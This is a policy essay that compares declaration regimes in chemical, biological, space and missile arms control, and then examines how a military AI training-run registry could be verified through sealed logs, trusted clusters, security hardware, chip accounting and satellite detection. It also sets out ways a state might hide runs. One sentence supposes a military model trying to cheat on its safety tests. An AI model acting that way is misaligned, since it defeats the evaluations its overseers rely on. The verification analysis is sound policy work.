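State declarations have revealed a great deal of military activity, including about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. They have also omitted some of the most important programmes, in Syria's case for more than a decade. Outsiders learned most from regimes that required detailed declarations. Omissions were discovered fastest when other states could observe the activity themselves.

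### What states declare about chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 members to destroy any they have. Members submit declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them.

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to file its first declaration. The OPCW's *Article III* requires it to list every chemical weapon that it owns or that is anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, with precise locations and a detailed inventory. It must also declare every factory that has made such weapons since 1 January 1946, and any laboratory or test site used mainly to develop them. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the state must give each factory's location down to the building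 number, and name its owners and every company that has run it since 1946. These companies would include a contractor that ran a nerve gas factory for an army in the 1950s.

A state may leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and never dug up, or dumped at sea before 1985. The article has no exception for military secrets.

By the end of 2024, eight states had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and 14 states had declared 97 production facilities, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). Russia and the United States accounted for more than 90 percent of the tonnage. The OPCW (2023) announced in July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last munition in any declared stockpile. Some declarations contradicted earlier government statements. In 1992, India had agreed with Pakistan that neither would possess chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared about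 1,000 tonnes.

The OPCW's public reports do not name one of the eight states, at that state's request. Outside experts generally believe it is South Korea. Inspectors still received a full declaration and verified the destruction of its weapons. An AI registry could offer a defence ministry similar protection, although rival governments would want to know more than the public does.

### Small quantities for defence research

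The Chemical Weapons Convention still lets armed forces make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to test masks, detectors and antidotes. Its Schedule 1 lists these chemicals, which include sarin and VX. A state can hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. It can make them at one small main facility, and can make up to 10 kilograms a year at one other site for protective work.

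A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to be in the declaration. This exemption doesn't apply to protective work, so the rules are stricter for a defence laboratory than for a university. Most AI rules instead exempt defence laboratories and cover civilian developers.

At least 90 days before each year begins, states must also declare the activities and production they expect at each Schedule 1 facility. For 2026, 21 of the 24 states with such facilities met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). They included the United States, China, India, Iran and Pakistan. Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities in 2024.

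Not all of these facilities are military, but the system shows that rival states can give one another's inspectors advance notice of sensitive defence work. The strict limits on quantity probably help, because a few kilograms of sarin for testing masks reveal little about a country's military strength.

States describe the rest of their defence against chemical attack, such as equipment and training, in a more general yearly report. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has a separate section on these national protective programmes.

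### Honest mistakes

Declarations often contain errors even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2002, years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Albania discovered about 16 tonnes of forgotten chemical weapons in old bunkers. Its government couldn't have declared them earlier because the officials responsible didn't know they existed.

Declarations of trade in chemicals contain many smaller errors. The exporting and importing states both declare large transfers of certain industrial chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them (70 percent) showed discrepancies. If an army trained a model on chips rented abroad and both states had to report the run, many mismatches might likewise come from different dates or methods of calculation. The registry would need staff to tell these apart from attempts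 to deceive it.

Inspections help to correct such errors. In 2024, the OPCW carried out 200 inspections at industrial and Schedule 1 sites, and in 108 of them inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. They recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance at these sites.

### How Syria's declaration fell apart

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Other countries removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from Syria, and the OPCW later announced that everything the country had declared had been destroyed, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. The OPCW had not confirmed that the declaration was complete, but people on social media took the announcement to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left, as the website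 Al-Bab (2025) points out.

The OPCW's experts had been questioning the declaration since 2014. They took samples, interviewed Syrian officials and compared the answers with the documents. In 2016 the organisation's head complained that many answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". Under this pressure, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six more chemical agents, and a substantial amount of munitions. Even so, 19 of the 26 issues the experts had raised were still open at the end of 2024.

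The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a penalty no state had received before, according to Newsday. President Bashar al-Assad's government still didn't correct the declaration. The OPCW could show that the declaration was incomplete but could not identify everything missing from it.

After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government handed over documents and let inspectors visit suspected sites. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. In June, Syria declared another production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation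 in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting.

The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. In November, the organisation's head reported that the continuing search had found equipment believed to have been used to make or deliver chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

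Even a willing government may be unable to fully correct a false declaration that it inherited. Syrian authorities are investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts the country's declaration will ever be completely accurate.

The duty to declare gave inspectors a legal basis for asking questions for more than ten years, and each implausible answer was evidence against the government. But the biggest discoveries came only after a change of government. In Libya, too, the new authorities declared chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi had hidden until his fall in 2011. A similar delay would make an AI registry nearly useless for early warning, because a model that a state hid in 2027 would probably be obsolete by the time a new government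 revealed it in 2039.

### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool that its members have never used, the "challenge inspection". Under Article IX, any member can demand one at any site in another member state, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The inspected state may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect its secrets, but it may not refuse the inspection.

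No state asked for a challenge inspection in Russia, despite an obvious occasion for one in 2018. The OPCW had confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, an attacker in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain accused Russia of keeping a secret programme, which Russia denied. The OPCW confirmed what the poison was but didn't identify its source.

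A government that requests a challenge inspection publicly accuses another government, and risks finding nothing and facing a retaliatory request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, observe that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. For AI, they recommend that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

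The US law implementing the convention, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 22*, also lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the president decides that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. This conflicts with the treaty's ban on refusing challenge inspections. No president is publicly known to have used the exemption. It covers only inspections, so the United States must still declare its facilities, but other states might be unable to check those declarations.

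Congress could add a similar clause to a law on AI reporting. The US government would then have to declare a training run that used a nuclear weapons laboratory's computer, but the president could keep inspectors out of the building.

The Salisbury attack also exposed a gap in the list of chemicals. Novichoks weren't on Schedule 1, so the yearly reporting rules for Schedule 1 facilities didn't cover them, although the convention had always banned their use as weapons. In 2019 the members changed the list for the first time in 22 years, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, including Novichoks.

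### Biological defence programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and its text doesn't require declarations. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year on forms called confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. Filing the forms is a political commitment, so a state that doesn't file probably isn't violating the treaty.

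Each form covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. States list their highest-security laboratories and vaccine factories, report unusual disease outbreaks, and describe any past offensive or defensive programmes since 1946. They also describe their current biodefence programme, including its aims, funding, main research, contractors and facilities. For each main facility, they give its location, laboratory size, number of staff and the types of germ studied there.

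That is much more than the model AI declaration would require, and many states don't file. In the early 2010s, about 70 of roughly 165 members submitted forms each year, or a little over 40 percent. Participation has since risen to slightly more than half. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed every year since 1989 and that its forms cover biodefence.

States have committed to filing the forms, but outsiders can read a state's forms only if that state agrees, according to *CBM statistics*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Few people analyse the forms, and Shearer, Potter and colleagues say in *BWC confidence-building measures* that low participation, restricted access and doubts about accuracy have all limited their value.

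Nobody is responsible for checking whether the forms that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention are true. The Soviet Union submitted forms from 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

States have been slow to improve the system. They last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a speaker at a 2025 meeting recorded by the United Nations. A working group that members set up in 2022 has been discussing transparency, compliance and verification. It held its ninth session in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

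### The American projects that weren't on the forms

On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects that the United States had not listed on its forms. In the first, called Clear Vision, the CIA had a contractor build and test a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The tests used harmless substitutes for the germs.

In the second, called Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory produced a harmless relative of anthrax. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

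The Bush administration said all this work was defensive and legal. Some former officials and arms control experts disagreed, particularly about the bomblet, because the convention bans equipment designed to spread germs for hostile purposes. There was a separate dispute over whether the projects should have been reported on the forms.

The argument for leaving the projects out rests partly on the wording of the forms. States only have to summarise the "principal" research in their biodefence programme, and to describe individual facilities that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to the programme. Bacchus reportedly cost about $1.6 million, a tiny part of American biodefence spending. The forms were also not legally binding, and a detailed description of the projects could have helped terrorists build a germ factory or find weaknesses in American defences.

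Critics could reply that the forms cover a country's whole biodefence programme, including work by intelligence agencies and contractors. States created the forms to reduce doubts and suspicions about one another's research. Copying a germ bomb is the kind of project that would raise suspicions if it came out later, and the United States would surely have objected if Russia or Iran had done the same in secret.

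The United States could reasonably argue that the wording did not require it to list each site. Its case for not mentioning this type of work at all was weaker, since a sentence about testing copies of foreign weapons would have revealed few technical details. No international body had the authority to settle the dispute.

In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed visits to laboratories. American officials told the *New York Times* that it did so partly to protect secret projects.

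A compute threshold would prevent part of this dispute, because a run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP whether or not a government considers the project important. A registry that covered only "principal" military runs would lead to the same arguments. Even with a fixed threshold, a government that trained a copy of a rival's cyberattack model to test its own defences might call the work intelligence gathering and not report it, unless the treaty covered training for any purpose.

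### Military satellites on the UN register

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires states to register the objects they launch into space with the United Nations. They must provide only five kinds of information:

- the name of the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- the basic measurements of the orbit
- the object's general function

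The convention has no military exemption, but states can describe an object's function very loosely. The United States has registered spy satellites under a stock phrase about practical uses of space technology "such as weather or communications". Russia often writes that a satellite is for assignments on behalf of its Ministry of Defence, which at least identifies the user. Neither description shows whether a satellite photographs missile bases or relays telephone calls. The convention also sets no fixed deadline. States register objects "as soon as practicable", usually after launch, so the register gives no advance warning.

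States have to give little detail about what they launch, and they register most of it. McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* compares the register with a list of 7,575 satellites and other payloads launched up to the end of 2016. States had registered 7,106 of them, or 93.8 percent. UNOOSA, the UN office that keeps the register, put the share at about 88 percent in July 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they count slightly different objects and some states register new satellites late.

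Of the 469 payloads missing from the register, only about 20 appear to have been left off deliberately and about 140 by accident. The deliberate omissions include two Soviet space-weapon tests from 1966, two Chinese military satellites, and a rumoured American satellite called Prowler from 1990. The United States also seems to have catalogued two secret manoeuvring spacecraft as debris and left them off the register. It registered four others in the same series, also as debris.

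These omitted payloads make up less than 0.3 percent of the total, but they include some that rival militaries would most want to know about. An AI registry could likewise list 99 percent of the world's large runs and still miss the most alarming one.

Outsiders can calculate these percentages because satellites are hard to hide completely. Governments track objects in orbit with radar and telescopes, the United States publishes most of its catalogue, and amateur astronomers look for what it leaves out. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the office's public index also shows which known objects remain unregistered. An AI registry would have no comparable list of training runs to check its entries against.

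### Notice of missile launches

States with long-range missiles test them regularly, and a test can look like the start of an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area. It doesn't have to include the purpose of the test or what the missile carries.

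These notices have continued despite bad relations between the two countries. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, which ended the treaty's inspections and detailed data exchanges. But Russia said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

Each side has a selfish reason to comply. Early-warning satellites detect a launch within minutes, so leaving a test off the list wouldn't hide it, and an unexplained launch could provoke a dangerous response. A government that secretly trains an AI model doesn't face these problems, because other states probably won't see the run start and nobody is likely to mistake it for an incoming attack.

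The Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding agreement from 2002, extends advance notice of missile launches to about 145 states and also covers space rockets. Each notice includes the general class of missile or rocket, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch window. Members also report each year how many they launched. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan haven't joined.

The code's two most important members did not follow it consistently. The United States sent no launch notices under the code until 2010, although it was notifying Russia under the 1988 agreement. The form was simple, but Russia still suspended its notices under the code for a time from 2008, partly because it thought the United States wasn't doing its share.

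A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI registry could fail similarly if a foreign ministry received notice of a rival's run but didn't pass it to the defence officials worried about the same data centre.

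### Less detail for more participation

The table compares the five arrangements. "Known omissions" includes suspected ones.

| Regime | Legal force | Military coverage | Detail required | Outside checking | Known omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding | Weapons, former factories and protective work | High, including inventories and exact buildings | Regular inspections; no challenge inspection so far | Syria and Libya deliberately; Albania by mistake |
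| Biological confidence-building forms | Political commitment | Biodefence programmes and past weapons programmes | Medium, including funding, research and facilities | None | Soviet weapons programme; American projects revealed in 2001 |
| Registration Convention | Binding | All satellites | Low, with a vague description of function | No inspections, but states and amateurs track objects | About 20 apparently deliberate omissions up to 2016 |
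| US-Soviet launch agreement | Binding | Long-range missile launches | Low: date, launch area and impact area | Each side's satellites and radar | No major case publicly known |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Political commitment | Ballistic missile and space launches | Low: class, area, direction and time | Satellites and radar of states that have them | American launches before 2010; Russian launches for a time from 2008 |

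States seem more willing to declare military activity when they have to say little about it. They register about nine in ten satellites on a form with five fields, while only about half of the biological convention's members fill in its much longer forms. Part of the difference is probably that a treaty requires states to register satellites. The effort involved may matter too, since even a small country with no biodefence programme has to survey its laboratories and disease outbreaks, or at least confirm that it has nothing to report.

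The Chemical Weapons Convention combines great detail with nearly universal membership, but its most detailed declarations concern weapons that states had agreed to destroy, so they gave up less by revealing them. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside. Few governments would agree to give up military AI, so an AI registry would have to cover programmes that they intended to continue. Governments have mostly accepted only short entries with vaguely stated purposes for large, continuing military work such as missile tests and spy satellites.

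This supports starting an AI registry with a short form that covers, for example, the size band and broad purpose in the model declaration. But rivals may learn too little from it to be reassured.

Short entries have also worked best when other states could see the activity anyway. A satellite is visible in orbit and a missile launch produces intense heat, so a government gains little by not reporting them. Biodefence research takes place inside buildings, as large training runs do, and journalists discovered the American biodefence projects before any foreign government had publicly raised them.

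## Can a secret training run be declared and checked without revealing it?

A state could let others check the size of a declared military training run without showing them the model, its data or its purpose. Inspectors could do some of this checking now, but the rest depends on equipment that nobody has built yet. Checking that the state has declared every run is much harder, and no current method can do it conclusively.

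Baker and colleagues break the problem into four checks. Two test whether a declaration is truthful, by establishing whether the run took place as described and whether it met any applicable rules, such as safety testing. The other two test whether declarations are complete, by looking for undeclared runs at known data centres and for undeclared data centres. A government with something to hide will exploit the weakest check, so its chance of being caught is roughly the chance that this check catches it.

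Whether a registry covers military runs depends on whether states declare all of them. A defence ministry that wanted to hide a run would file nothing rather than a false entry, because any entry draws attention to the site. Inspectors could then confirm that ten declarations were accurate without knowing about an eleventh run.

### Checking a declared run at a classified site

The military laboratory from the model declaration, for example, trains on 50,000 H100s for sixty days. The state has declared only the run's size band, between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

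The upper limit is easy to check. At peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in sixty days, or about 5.2 × 10^26 in an 8-bit number format, which doubles the speed. Inspectors could establish that the run stayed below 10^27 FLOP without an exact chip count, as long as they could confirm that the site held fewer than about 96,000 H100s.

The lower limit is harder to establish, because the chips might have stood idle while the state declared a fictitious run. Sealed records could help. The laboratory puts a file, such as the log of the run, through a public formula that turns it into a short string of characters called a hash, and gives the registry only the hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If a dispute arises later, the laboratory can hand over the file, and an inspector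 can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

Hashing alone does not protect short facts. If the file contained only the run's exact FLOP total, a rival could hash every plausible total until one matched the laboratory's hash. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A more ambitious version would cover everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on the cables that hash all the traffic and send an auditor only the hashes. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything the auditor receives. The auditor can later pick hashes at random and ask the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. If one record in a thousand is false,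 3,200 random picks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It is better suited to companies than to armies because it is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of an undeclared run out of the building. A company has to send something out to serve its customers, but an army could train and use a model in the same isolated building, so nothing suspicious would cross the cables. Monitoring the connections between the chips would help, and the team plans to describe that separately.

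A genuine seal doesn't prove that the log describes real training. To test that, the two sides could repeat parts of the run on a small cluster of chips, which Baker and colleagues call a "trusted cluster". The verifying side would supply and operate the chips, while the inspected state would guard the building and control what information left it, ideally only a pass or a fail. The laboratory would bring copies of the model saved during training, and the two sides would rerun randomly chosen stretches to check whether the results roughly matched the original run.

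A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 50 hours to repeat one hour of training done on 50,000 H100s, so repeating ten randomly chosen hours would take about three weeks. If a laboratory had invented a fifth of its records, inspectors would have an 89 percent chance of catching it this way. But a skilled laboratory might fake records that pass the test without doing the training, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this. There is not yet a cluster that rival states trust, and some defence ministries would refuse to load a secret model onto chips supplied by a rival, even in a guarded room.

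### What inspectors could do with limited access

Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave, without waiting for any of this equipment. At a classified site, officials of the inspected state would accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control. The inspectors would read cameras and meters on site, so the devices would need no outside connection. They could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

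The state would find such visits easier to accept if the cluster were located away from its other secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this separation as a best practice. It would be hard to arrange for a computer like El Capitan, which is inside a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for. To check that, inspectors could add up the computation in all the declared runs and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. The result depends heavily on how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose the laboratory says that its 50,000 chips ran at 40 percent of peak for all sixty days. If they really ran at 50 percent, they would have finished the declared run in 48 days, leaving twelve days for a secret run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With 200,000 chips, the secret run could reach 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP,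 which is above the reporting threshold.

Power meters would make undeclared computing easier to detect, because chips generally use more electricity when they do more work. But the electricity used per operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chip. Baker and colleagues therefore expect such measurements to suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

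The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a state to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't adequately verify, and to let inspectors or approved devices confirm that the chips stay off. A defence ministry might accept this for spare chips, but is unlikely to accept it for the cluster that runs its intelligence systems.

### Hardware that releases only a short statement

Future chips could do much of this checking themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor would record what the chip did and sign statements about it, for example that a training run used less than 10^27 FLOP. Other states could check the signature without seeing the records behind it.

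They suggest fitting these devices in government and military data centres as well as commercial ones. A military centre could be cut off from all outside networks, with only brief statements of compliance leaving it. Besides confirming that the state had declared a run truthfully, the devices could show that no other large run had taken place at that known site, if they recorded nearly everything the chips did.

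The same records could make warnings more believable. If a military model tried to cheat on its safety tests, the state might want to warn its rivals. The rivals might suspect a trick to slow them down, but a signed record of the incident would give them a reason to take the warning seriously.

Nobody has yet produced a version that rival states would trust. The states would first have to agree on a design, supervise the factories and keep a register of the devices. Existing security features aren't good enough for this. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features made by Intel and AMD. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for a device that locks itself if the processors' results don't match, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

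Estimates of how long this would take differ. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose hardware in data centres and one data centre that both sides trust. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so they don't think military secrecy rules out checking. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI inside weapons.

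As Aarne and Petrie point out, the hardware also can't provide evidence about data centres that don't have it, where states might continue an AI race in secret. Better engineering wouldn't solve this problem, but fitting the devices to every new AI chip would shrink it over time. For older chips, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, then a recall of some chips to add the devices. They expect the census to find most chips quite easily, because a few large companies own them. But they think it would be very difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records.

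### Counting the world's chips

Chip accounting compares the number of chips that factories have made with the number that inspectors can locate. It relies on very few companies being able to make them. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An international body could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation until its owner destroyed it.

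Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a country has bought a million chips and secretly moved 50,000 of them to an undeclared military site. If inspectors have a complete list of serial numbers and ask to see 100 chips chosen at random, they have a 99.4 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 10,000 are missing, they would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95 percent chance.

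A missing chip proves little by itself, because chips also fail or get lost. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could let some chips "go missing" and use them in a secret data centre. They suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that unexplained losses stay rare.

The method also requires a complete list, since inspectors can't ask for a chip the factory never recorded. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think no country could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because the process is too large and complex. But a government with an open chip industry could order a factory to under-report its output. Foreign customs and bank records might reveal chips the country imported, but not those it made at home.

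Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. According to Epoch AI, an H100-equivalent is a measure of peak 8-bit computing power, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3.

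The table shows what a state could do with 1 percent of each total, assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 percent utilisation.

| Estimate for the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 1 percent | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 200,000 | 14 days |
| Operating, with a three-month delay | 16 million | 160,000 | 18 days |
| Operating, with a six-month delay | 12 million | 120,000 | 24 days |

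The first two rows differ by 4 million chips, which is 25 times as many as a state would need to finish a reportable run in under three weeks. If a state took a year, it could reach 10^26 FLOP with about 8,000 H100s, or 0.05 percent of the middle estimate.

Outside researchers' counts are far less precise than that. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Five percent of those would be enough for the 50,000-chip run in the example. An official count could be much more precise, because manufacturers and their customers hold unpublished sales and delivery records.

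### Finding a site that nobody declared

Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a data centre with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

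A program built by the researcher Joshua Clymer to find data centres in satellite images shows the same pattern. In a small test, it detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the patient state with 8,000 H100s would need only about 8 megawatts, just below the size the program could detect.

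These figures are for a data centre that nobody is trying to hide. A state could build one underground or pump its heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although they think the largest would be hard to hide. The military laboratory in the example, with 50,000 chips, is in the middle of that range.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could put a data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be hard to notice. A military base with its own generators might not appear in the grid's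 records at all.

Splitting a run between sites would make it even harder to find. Five data centres with 10,000 chips each could do the work of one with 50,000 if the connections between them were good. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spying to show only the broad outline of a country's computing, such as its investments in chips and power, not what the chips are calculating.

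People are another possible source of information about a secret training run. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on its first Gemini models lists more than 1,200. Builders, electricians and suppliers would also know that a site existed. If dozens of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, a foreign intelligence agency would probably notice. Intelligence agencies have found secret nuclear sites before inspectors did, and a registry could rely on tips from them.

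Baker and colleagues suggest a way to protect people who want to report a hidden run. The state would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifying side, and every visit would last the same amount of time so that nobody could tell who had reported anything. Staff could also check parts of the declaration against what they knew of their own work. This might work at a company, but a defence ministry would be far less willing to send people with top-secret clearances to private meetings with foreign officials. It could also limit the project to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

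### Do these methods work equally for companies and states?

The equipment works the same way on a company's chips as on an army's. The rules determine whether the owner must install it and who must explain a discrepancy.

| Method | Under company reporting | Under state reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records and repeated training | Companies keep the records and open them on request; government laboratories need not | Government laboratories can have the same duty |
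| Limited-access inspection | Domestic law can open company sites | The treaty must also open government sites |
| Security hardware | A government can leave its own chips unequipped | The treaty can require the hardware on government chips |
| Chip accounting | The trail ends when a government buys the chips | The government must account for the chips it buys |
| Satellites, power data and intelligence | May reveal a government cluster that nobody had to declare | May reveal a breach |
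| Whistleblowers | Staff can report a company's missing run; a ministry's run breaks no rule | Staff can report a ministry's missing run, but may face prosecution |

A company's report is easier to check for truthfulness than a state's, because the home government can inspect the company and may have good reasons to do so. Other states or an international body would have to check a state's report, since the government would otherwise be inspecting itself.

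State reporting has a clear advantage over company reporting in chip accounting, because a defence ministry that bought 200,000 chips would have to show where they were and which large training runs had used them. That helps only if the accounts include the sale, so neither kind of reporting would find chips that a state had secretly made or smuggled.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each reflected how much doubt a government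 would accept and how much spying it feared.

They never agreed on a number, and other disputes remained. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The two countries went on to explode hundreds of nuclear weapons underground.

An AI registry could end up with a similar gap if negotiators couldn't agree on access to military sites. They might leave those sites out and keep the parts that were easy to check. Opponents of the test ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was unclear whether a country could do it without being caught. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same kind of argument about training runs split between dozens of small sites.

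Even with better measurements, governments could disagree about how many hidden chips a treaty can tolerate. Suppose inspectors could guarantee that no state was hiding more than 1 percent of the world's 16 million operating chips, or 160,000. A state hiding that many could still carry out about 20 secret runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. Lowering the limit to 0.05 percent would reduce that to one. A government worried about a single military model might still reject the treaty, while one that cared only about runs of 10^28 FLOP would find the 1 percent limit sufficient, because such a run would take 160,000 chips about five years.

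More inspections would reduce the doubt but also give rivals more chances to spy. Even a series of brief compliance statements could reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, especially if a rival compared them with satellite images and job advertisements. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the other side demands more access. An inspection also comes too late to serve as a warning if it uncovers a secret run after the army has copied the model.

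Daley suggests joint technical tests before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their work later contributed to the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. AI would need much shorter trials. In one, a company could hide a secret run of known size in an ordinary commercial data centre, and inspectors from several countries could try to find it. The results would give negotiators some idea of how much more seven inspections would catch than three.
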